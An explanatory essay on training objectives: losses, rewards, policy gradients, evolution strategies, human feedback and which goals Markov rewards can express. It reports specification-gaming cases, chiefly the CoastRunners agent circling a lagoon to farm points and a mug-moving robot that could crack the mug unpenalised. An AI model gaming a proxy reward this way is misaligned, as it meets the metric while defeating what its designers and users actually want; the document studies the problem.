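# Why training needs a written objective, and how objectives can be learned from open-ended settings

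## What a training objective is, and what it means to write one down

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules it will follow. A programmer sets up a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training then changes the parameters a little at a time so that the model does better on some measure, called the training objective. Somebody has to supply a way of computing this measure before training can begin, but nobody knows a formula for much of what people want from AI, such as a good essay or a considerate assistant. Some researchers conclude that current methods work only for goals that a designer has specified in advance. Others have built systems that learn an objective from people or generate their own tasks. How much they disagree depends a good deal on what counts as specifying an objective.

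### Models, losses and rewards

Suppose the task is to predict how many minutes a bicycle courier needs for a trip. The simplest model has one parameter, w, and predicts w times the distance in kilometres. The data are two past trips, one of 2 km that took 10 minutes and one of 4 km that took 18. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures the model's error on an example. A common choice is the squared error, the gap between prediction and truth multiplied by itself. Averaged over n trips, it is

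L(w) = (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the length of trip i and yᵢ the time it took. With w = 3 the model predicts 6 and 12 minutes, the squared errors are 16 and 36, and the loss is 26. With w = 4 the loss drops to 4, and with w = 4.6 to 0.4, which is as low as it goes.

Here a line of algebra gives the best w. A large neural network has billions of parameters and no such shortcut, so the training software estimates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats. The formula above squares and averages the mistakes, but the recorded times yᵢ from the courier's log determine what counts as a mistake.

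Reinforcement learning trains a system without recorded correct answers. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, which training increases. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one complete attempt at the task is an episode. Take a robot in a maze that loses one point for every step until it gets out. At the first junction, the left passage reaches the exit in 4 steps and the right passage in 10. The policy initially chooses each passage with equal probability, so an episode earns −7 on average. After a number of episodes, the left turns have the better totals, and the training software raises the probability of turning left. Policy gradients are one family of methods for turning such totals into parameter changes. When the policy turns left nine times in ten, the average is −4.6. A loss with its sign flipped can serve as a reward, so the word "objective"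 covers both.

### Three meanings of "written down"

Mathematicians have a strict standard for writing a quantity down, called the closed form, but they have never agreed on its exact limits. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call the notion "commonplace, yet virtually devoid of rigor". Uncontroversial closed forms have a finite number of symbols and use only arithmetic and a short list of familiar functions, such as roots, exponentials and logarithms. Squared error on the courier's trips clearly qualifies, since it uses only subtraction, multiplication and a finite sum.

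A written objective can be a program rather than a closed-form formula. For a game of Go, a short program can apply the rules to the final board, count the points on each side and return 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Software engineers do something similar with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. The share of tests passed can then serve as a reward. A scoring program may contain loops, look-up tables or a whole physics simulator, but it is still written down in the ordinary sense that people can read it before training starts and argue about what it will favour.

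When a teacher gives an essay 7 out of 10, a training process could use that number as a reward, but the teacher cannot state the rule that led from the text to the number. She can give reasons, but a stranger could not reproduce her marks from those reasons alone. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), a paper on extending training with automatically checked rewards to tasks that lack a check, describes the true objective in creative writing and summarisation as a hidden function Q(x, y), the quality of output y for request x, with no verifier. Part of the explanation, given in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), is that an open-ended request has many valid answers, and an answer can satisfy some aspects of the request while failing others, so a single deterministic test would lump together very different failures. In the teacher's case, all that exists in advance is the procedure of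 showing her the essay and recording the number.

In software, a program and a person can sometimes score the same piece of work, so their scores can be compared. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents of early 2025 often produced code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because its tests had gaps, its formatting was poor or its general quality was low. In METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores a change by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the changes that passed, depending on the model, according to the trade publication LeadDev.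 Those proportions apply to particular models, and later ones may write code that maintainers like better, but the tests would still give the same score to an acceptable change and an unacceptable one if both passed.

These meanings are nested, since any closed form can run as a program, and any program is a procedure that returns a score. Moving from formulas to programs to human judges makes it possible to train for more goals, but the only way to find out what the teacher will reward is to show her an essay.

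### The claim that objectives must come first

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tim Rudner and Helen Toner (2021) write that the typical design of machine learning algorithms "forces system designers to write down ...", and that this function is only a simplified proxy for what the designers really want. A proxy is an objective that stands in for the real aim because a computer can calculate it. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, said in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* that researchers build AI systems assuming they have an infallible specification of the best behaviour in every situation, "as though it were handed down to us from God", but that they never actually have one.

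Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner, but answering emails or running a business does not come with a reward function. The objective for such tasks exists only in the intentions of the user, who has at best an implicit understanding of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), describes training as specifying an objective and letting gradient descent (the method of small parameter changes described above) search for a network that does well on it. He therefore expects the most progress on tasks where a computer can verify success. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that training on automatically verifiable rewards, in its standard form, fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, because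 no program can check whether the output is correct.

The claim is false if "specified" means given in closed form, and Go is a counterexample. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from a signal that indicated whether it had won or lost, which Shah calls a perfect specification for that game. If "specified" means written as a program that anyone could read beforehand, the claim fits much of practice but not all of it. Rudner and Toner themselves describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human judgments. People compared pairs of short videos several hundred times, each time picking the one that looked more like a backflip. Nobody had a program for recognising backflips beforehand. The software learned to predict people's choices and rewarded the robot accordingly, an arrangement known as a reward model.

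On the loosest reading, training needs only something that returns a score for whatever the system does. The backflip experiment needed this too, since without the comparisons the robot would have had nothing to learn from. But the designers have then fixed only how the scores will arise, and they may have no description of good behaviour. So it does not follow from the way training works that machines can pursue only goals somebody has spelled out. The weaker claim still holds that somebody must arrange for scores, and that these may not match what anyone wants.

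### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Rudner and Toner describe the mismatch between scores and wishes by distinguishing what designers want, what they put into the system and what the system does. Their example is a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug goes from one place to another within a certain time, without the mug or anything else getting broken. The design specification is what the designers build in. It might be a mathematical expression that gives the robot points for staying clear of nearby things and subtracts points for slowness or a wrong final position. That expression has no term for breakage, so a robot that slams the mug down on exactly the right spot and cracks it loses no points. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe when the robot is working.

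The gap can also come from the data, where it is harder to see. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The wish was to rate strong candidates highly, but the design specification amounted to rating candidates highly if they resembled earlier hires. The model learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner report that engineers took several months to discover this, and that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice. The fault was in the training data. The system's formulas were not wrong in themselves, just as the courier's squared error is not wrong when somebody has falsified the log.

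The standard example of a proxy going wrong comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016, OpenAI researchers were training reinforcement learning agents on it and other games. Most players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

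The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

The training succeeded by the only measure it had, which was the score. The game's own code computed the score, so the objective was about as fully written down as an objective can be, and a better optimiser would have circled the lagoon more efficiently. The mistake was to assume that pursuing points would lead to racing. It does for people, who already know what a race is when they start playing.

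DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a partial reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns every position a value and rewards only the change in value from one position to the next. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that returns to where it started gains no net reward from circling. This fixes the problem in this game, but someone has to know in advance how much each position is worth. Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or having the agent infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They warned that learning from other games could also go wrong. For instance, an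 agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

One boat in one game is weak evidence about how often proxies fail, and Clark and Amodei themselves say that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. But the episode does show how little it takes for a proxy to fail, and it helps that anyone watching can see the failure at once.

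### Tasks with and without an algorithmic training signal

The spectator can make a judgment about racing that the scoring program cannot. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where such judgments can come from. They use "training signal" to mean the labels, rewards or other information that training uses to evaluate how well a system is doing. A task has an "algorithmic" training signal if a program can evaluate the goal automatically, or if an algorithm can generate examples of correct behaviour. Winning at Go has such a signal. Sorting a list of numbers does too, because a program can check the order. The sorting example comes from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the plain-language account of the same work. The researchers say that most useful tasks have no algorithmic training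 signal.

When a program cannot supply the training signal, a person often can, by performing the task or judging an attempt at it. Some tasks, such as managing the security of a big computer network, are too large for any one person to perform or judge. Christiano and colleagues give an example of each kind of task for supervised learning, where the system learns from correct answers, and for reinforcement learning.

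| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Image classification is in the human column even though its loss has a well-defined formula, because the labels in that formula come from people. A written loss does not make a task algorithmic if the content of the objective comes in through the data.

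Human evaluation is useful only if the judging is manageable. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is plausible for backflips, but they note that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They still expect an accompanying explanation to be easier to check than to produce. A person might be able to judge the result of an economic policy after watching growth for several years, but that is far too slow for training. Christiano and colleagues observe that designers tend to use a short-term proxy in such cases.

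Their proposal, iterated amplification, tries to create a training signal for tasks that lack one. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. The loss is ordinary prediction error, but nobody has written down what a good answer is; that stays implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, the method came close to ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of answers. An algorithm could compute the correct answers to all five problems, which let the researchers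 check the results, and a hand-coded program stood in for the person. The researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can break down real tasks in this way.

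## What gradient descent and search need from an objective

The optimiser is the part of the training software that decides how to change a model's parameters. A teacher's mark or a spectator's opinion of a race can train the model only if the optimiser can use it. Ordinary gradient descent needs the derivative of a loss. Policy gradients can use one number for each output, and evolution strategies can use one number for each altered copy of the model.

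### Gradient descent and the derivative of the loss

A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. For the courier model, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is

dL/dw = (2/n) Σ xᵢ·(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)

At w = 3 this comes to −32, so a small increase in w lowers the loss by about 32 times that increase. Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. With a learning rate of 0.01, w goes from 3 to 3.32 and the loss falls from 26 to about 16.8. A model with many parameters has one derivative for each parameter, and the list of these derivatives is the gradient.

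A neural network computes its output in layers. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working back through the layers, multiplying the derivatives of the successive steps. The first of these is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, so the calculation cannot start without it. Squared error has this derivative, and so does the usual loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A loss without a closed form, such as one computed by a physics simulator, also works if every step in the computation has a derivative.

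Many useful scoring programs fail this condition. If the score is the number of unit tests passed, a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the generated code unchanged, so the score stays the same and the derivative is zero. When the code does change, the score jumps. *Learning Through Exploration*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, gives two more general reasons why backpropagation cannot run through a reward. The system observes the reward only for the action it picks, and that reward comes from something outside the model, such as an opponent or the physical world, that the software cannot differentiate.

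Machine translation has the same difficulty. Its developers have long used BLEU, a measure of how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. BLEU has no usable derivative, and if users rate the translations instead, nobody knows the function that determines their ratings, as the tutorial *Taming Wild Reward Functions* points out. Developers can train on the ordinary word-by-word loss and hope that BLEU improves, but that loss doesn't account for the measure they care about. The loss also requires correct outputs for comparison, which can be hard to get. In some question-answering systems, the model has to write a database query, and people can easily supply the correct answer to the question but not the query.

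### Policy gradients and the score-function estimator

Policy gradients avoid differentiating the reward by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead. Write p(x) for the probability that the policy produces output x, which depends on the parameters θ, and r(x) for the score that x receives. The average score is

J = Σ p(x)·r(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The aim is to find ∇J, the gradient of J with respect to θ. The score of a given output does not depend on θ, so r(x) behaves like a constant:

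∇J = Σ r(x)·∇p(x)

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible essay. But multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) changes nothing, and it turns the sum into something that sampling can estimate:

∇J = Σ p(x)·r(x)·∇p(x)/p(x)

By the rules of calculus, ∇p(x)/p(x) is the gradient of log p(x). A sum weighted by the probabilities p(x) is an average over the outputs that the policy actually produces, which mathematicians write as E:

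∇J = E[ r(x)·∇log p(x) ]

The training software therefore samples some outputs, multiplies each one's score by ∇log p(x), and averages the results. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. ("Score function" is the statistical term for ∇log p(x) and does not refer to the judge's scores.) According to *The likelihood-ratio gradient*, a post on the blog Graduate Descent, the estimator requires being able to sample outputs and to evaluate log p(x) and r(x) for each sample. The reward can come from "human annotators or impenetrable perl scripts".

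Suppose a policy answers A with probability p and B otherwise. Its one parameter, θ, sets p through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0, p is 0.5. A judge scores A as 1 and B as 0 without explaining why. For the sigmoid, ∇log p(x) is 1 − p when the answer is A and −p when it is B, which here gives 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the score gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 for B. Each answer is equally likely, so the estimates average 0.25.

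Someone who knew the judge's rule could check this. The average payment is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1−p), which is also 0.25. The software has found the true gradient from the payments alone. With a learning rate of 1, an average step moves θ to 0.25 and raises the chance of answering A to about 0.56.

The same trick works for whole episodes. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. A system can therefore learn a game without a model of its rules or of the opponent.

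The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) explain in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* that this makes it possible to guarantee that training will converge. Single estimates can still be far off. Suppose the judge gives A a reward of 105 and B a reward of 100. The true gradient is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, but a sampled A now gives 52.5 and a sampled B gives −50. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of 102.5, from every reward. Then A gives 2.5 × 0.5 and B gives −2.5 × (−0.5), which both equal 1.25. In real problems some noise remains, but a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer reduces it without changing the average. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to the same request and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

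### Evolution strategies and other black-box search

Policy gradients still need a policy whose probabilities have derivatives. Black-box search does without even that, because it only tries out different parameters and compares the scores. In evolution strategies, the software makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and runs every copy to get one number, F. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that scored well:

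θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ)·εᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, εᵢ is the normally distributed noise for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, and α is the learning rate. This is the score-function estimator again, but now the parameters are sampled instead of the output. For a normal distribution, ∇log p equals ε/σ.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as following a blurred version of the objective. Suppose a policy always answers A if θ is above 0 and B otherwise, θ is −0.5, and the judge again gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. A slight change in θ doesn't change the score, so the ordinary derivative is zero. With noise of size σ = 1, about 31 percent of the copies land above 0, answer A and score 1. All of those copies received positive noise, so the average of F·ε is positive,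 about 0.35, and θ moves up.

| Optimiser | What must have a derivative | What the objective must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The loss and the model | The derivative of the loss at each output |
| Policy gradients | The policy's log-probabilities | One number per sampled output or episode |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing | One number per altered copy of the model |

This freedom is useful when the goal depends on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scored a model on how its answer to a question related to its answer to a second question about its own knowledge. The model handled the two questions as separate inputs, so standard backpropagation could not calculate a gradient across them, and the paper used evolution strategies instead.

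The drawback is that each trial yields only one number, while backpropagation yields a derivative for every parameter. The lecture notes *Derivative Free Optimization* show that, on smooth bowl-shaped problems, simple random search takes longer than gradient descent by a factor of roughly the number of parameters. That would make it impractical for a model with billions of parameters. In practice the gap has been much smaller. Salimans and colleagues matched a standard reinforcement learning method on most Atari games using three to ten times as much data, and they argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters.

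Evolution strategies have worked on language models, at least on those that have already had their main training. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust every parameter in models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 noisy copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0 to 60.5 percent correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 percent. Countdown is a narrow test, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the results of evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning across many domains.

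Training from scratch seems to need far more trials. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that computes using only whole numbers, which makes backpropagation awkward. They increased the number of model copies per step to 1,048,576 and concluded that this kind of training needs large populations of copies.

### Requirements on an evaluation procedure

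Training therefore requires some procedure that scores behaviour, but not a closed form or any written rule. The procedure must be able to run very often and distinguish usefully between the things the model does now, and its scores must stay meaningful when the model starts doing things nobody has seen before.

The example with the judge shows how much the distinctions matter. If the policy answers A only once in a thousand times, the gradient p(1−p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. The other 999 samples get no reward, a problem known as sparse rewards. The judge is as accurate as before, but a batch of samples will often contain no A, and then the estimated gradient is exactly zero. Graduate Descent gives the example of running around a maze at random, where almost no path gets out and even the exact gradient would be practically zero. Evolution strategies have the same problem if no copy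 scores better than the others. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that the noisy copies tended to repeat a single action whatever was on the screen. They had to change how the network processed its input before the copies behaved differently enough to get occasional rewards.

A procedure can also give every output a different score and still be of little use for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. An essay marker that gives gibberish 0 and every readable essay between 0.990 and 0.991 could rank all the essays correctly, but its reward variance would be tiny for a model that already writes readable essays. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in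 proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved that a reward model can work well for one language model and be nearly useless for another. In their experiments, training on a stand-in reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true one, because the stand-in separated the outputs more widely.

Noise makes it harder to tell better actions from worse ones. A player may make 200 moves and then learn only that the game is lost, not which move was the mistake, and a player who makes a good move can still lose because the opponent was lucky. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies does not grow with episode length. This gives evolution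 strategies an advantage on long tasks where actions have lasting effects.

Random mistakes by the judge can slow training without changing its direction. If he rewards the wrong answer one time in five, A gets an average reward of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. The average gradient drops from 0.25 to 0.15 but still points towards A, so training needs more samples. Averaging cannot remove a consistent mistake, such as a habit of giving higher rewards to longer answers.

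An objective has to give meaningful scores to new behaviour because the policy produces its own training data, and its outputs change as it learns. A table of marks for a thousand essays cannot score a new one. The CoastRunners score did return a number for a boat going round in circles, but that number no longer had anything to do with racing. Razin and colleagues caution that a reward model's accuracy on a standard set of outputs can similarly mislead, because training may lead to outputs quite unlike those in the set.

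### The cost of asking people

People can often judge unfamiliar behaviour, such as the boat's circling, and can make fine distinctions, but they are slow. If a training run has ten million episodes and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one, judging them all takes about 27,800 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If the designers then change the model and start again, they need new judgments.

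The time needed depends heavily on the optimiser. With a population of 1,048,576, as in the largest run by Sarkar and colleagues, spending ten seconds judging each copy would take about 2,900 hours per step. With the 30 copies that Qiu and colleagues used, a step would take five minutes and a thousand steps about 83 hours, if one answer were enough to judge a copy. One answer is a very noisy measure of a model with billions of parameters, so a realistic figure would be higher. Developers usually collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model on them as a faster substitute for the people.

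### People in the training loop

Some methods put a person directly in the training loop, and a small amount of that person's attention can teach an agent a lot. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The software fits a function that predicts the trainer's signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not plan for future approval, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the long-term effects. This makes it much easier to find out which of many moves was the mistake.

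People need time to react, so the software also has to work out which action a key press refers to. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car took a new action about every 0.15 seconds, and the software spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

They also had nine people train agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average, although they had no access to the game's score. Search methods that used the score learned nothing in their first few hundred games, but after thousands of games they were clearing hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. The simple linear function that predicted the trainers'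 signals may be partly to blame, because it limited what the agent could learn from them.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced that function with a deep neural network and applied it to the Atari game Bowling. Standard reinforcement learning fails on this game even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the reward is sparse. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. So few signals were enough partly because the researchers had trained part of the network beforehand on images from the game, and because the software used each signal many times. Unlike most office tasks, Bowling offers only four actions and lets a person see fairly quickly whether a throw was good.

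Trainers' feedback can also change during training. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that people raise their standards as the agent improves. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of an action and not on how the agent currently behaves, while other methods drop that assumption. It is also hard to keep trainers' attention. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made the agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse.

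In interactive evolution, the software shows a set of designs, the user selects the ones they like without having to give numerical scores, and the software makes altered copies of those for the next round. This suits goals that nobody can put into a formula, such as attractiveness, but people tire of selecting. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier research that found a normal session lasts 10 to 20 rounds. The Picbreeder website let users evolve pictures and continue from pictures that others had published, so no single person had to do all the selecting. Published pictures averaged about 151 rounds of selection, including their ancestors' rounds, and fewer than 2 percent of the top-rated pictures had evolved within 20 rounds.

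Sharing the work did not produce many judgments. In its first three years, the site collected over 155,000 selections and 7,500 published pictures. At that rate, ten million selections would take more than 190 years. Most visitors only looked, and the ten most active users published over half of the top-rated pictures. Users' ratings gave some guidance about which pictures to develop, since a top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures overall. But most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, so a program that bred only from top-rated pictures would have missed many of them. Picbreeder helped inspire novelty search, which selects designs for being different instead of for scoring well.

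## Which goals a numerical reward can express

Even if a judge could score every step of every training run, the training software would still receive only numbers, usually one per step, and add them up. Whether such sums can represent every goal is a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it since 2021.

### Markov decision processes and the reward hypothesis

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A transition is one step from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. A Markov reward depends only on the latest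 transition, so it assigns a fixed number R(s, a, s′) to each transition.

The discounted return of an episode is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, the maze robot that loses a point per step gets −3.44 for the 4-step route and −6.51 for the 10-step route. The value of a policy is its average return from the starting state, and training looks for a policy with a high value.

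In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected, or average, total of a "received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the signal is the reward. If the hypothesis is true, a system good enough at maximising reward could in principle pursue any goal. But Sutton's statement of it does not define "goals" or "well thought of".

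### Preferences that fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replaced these phrases with definitions. A history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. They assume that a goal is a set of preferences between histories, and also between lotteries over histories, since an action can have several possible outcomes. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. A reward captures the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. The discount factor may differ from one transition to the next, so one definition covers several kinds of task.

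Under these assumptions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four in the table come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate. |
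| Independence | Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. |
| Continuity | If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a toss for an apple or chocolate exactly as good as a banana. |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same experience in front of two histories can shrink the gap between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but cannot reverse it. |

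Independence is the least obvious of the four older axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The choice makes no difference if the coin came up chocolate, and otherwise it is between an apple and a banana, as before.

The four older axioms guarantee a utility, a number u(h) for each history h, such that the better lottery always has the higher average utility. This already gives a reward of a sort, since each step can earn the change in utility that it brings. But the change may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or a judge would need a complete memory to calculate it. Temporal indifference removes this problem, because it implies that

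u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where t·h is the transition t followed by the history h. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the rule over and over gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The result has a computer-checked proof. It makes the reward hypothesis true for goals that satisfy the five axioms and false for the others.

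Preferences that include a limit on an average can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a firm wants a robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Driving fast, the robot delivers 10 parcels a day and breaks 2. Driving slowly, it delivers 4 and breaks none. The firm prefers slow driving because fast driving exceeds the limit. Now suppose that a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot goes out. Slow driving then averages 2 deliveries and no breakages a day, while fast driving averages 5 deliveries and 1 breakage, which is within the limit. The firm now prefers fast driving, and this reversal violates independence.

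If the firm drops the coin toss, its best plan is to have the robot drive fast on a random half of the days, for an average of 7 deliveries and 1 breakage. To get this behavior, the firm might try a reward of 1 per delivery minus a penalty c per breakage. Fast driving earns 10 − 2c a day and slow driving earns 4, so the robot earns the most by always driving fast if c is below 3 and always driving slowly if c is above 3. At exactly 3, every mixture earns the same, so the robot has no reason to choose half and half. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such constraints can fall outside their definition of a goal.

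### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead. They imagined a designer who must choose a reward that gets a learning agent to do a task. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, each better than every policy outside the set. Or the designer might rank the policies, perhaps leaving some unranked, or rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For each of these three kinds of task, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

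Their central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a robot starts in room A and alternates between rooms A and B whatever it does. Each room has a red and a green button, and the robot presses one on every visit. It must press either red in A and green in B, or green in A and red in B. A Markov reward for this environment consists of four numbers, one for each button in each room.

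Pressing red in A and green in B has to beat pressing red in both. Over one round trip, this means

r(A, red) + γ·r(B, green) > r(A, red) + γ·r(B, red)

and so r(B, green) must be greater than r(B, red). Later round trips multiply both sides by the same factor and change nothing. But pressing green in A and red in B also has to beat pressing green in both:

r(A, green) + γ·r(B, red) > r(A, green) + γ·r(B, green)

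This requires r(B, red) to be greater than r(B, green), which contradicts the first result. No choice of four numbers can express the task, even though the instruction is easy to follow. The task violates the temporal indifference axiom because the better button in B depends on which button the robot pressed in A.

Abel and colleagues also checked how often this happens. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express some but not all of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their tasks at random, so we can't infer much from these shares about how often a real designer would run into the problem.

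The designer of a reward also needs to know which environment the agent will work in. The researchers proved that, for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

The button task becomes easy if the state also records the last button pressed. The robot can then earn a reward of 1 whenever it presses a button of a different colour from the last one, and this reward depends only on the latest transition between the enlarged states.

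A reward machine adds this kind of memory systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and has not yet been served. A reward machine for this goal needs two internal states, "nobody waiting" and "somebody waiting". A request switches the machine to "somebody waiting". A delivery then gives a reward of 1 and switches it back, while a delivery when nobody is waiting gives none. The policy receives the machine's state along with the state of the room, so an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the task. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that a machine with a finite number of internal states cannot keep an unlimited count of, for instance, the robot's visits to a place.

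Linear temporal logic describes a goal as a statement about the whole course of events. It adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a robot has to reach an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The formula is

(not broken) until office

Designers who also want the decorations to stay unbroken after the robot arrives would instead write "(eventually office) and (always not broken)". The formula is either true or false for any run, and the objective is the probability that it is true.

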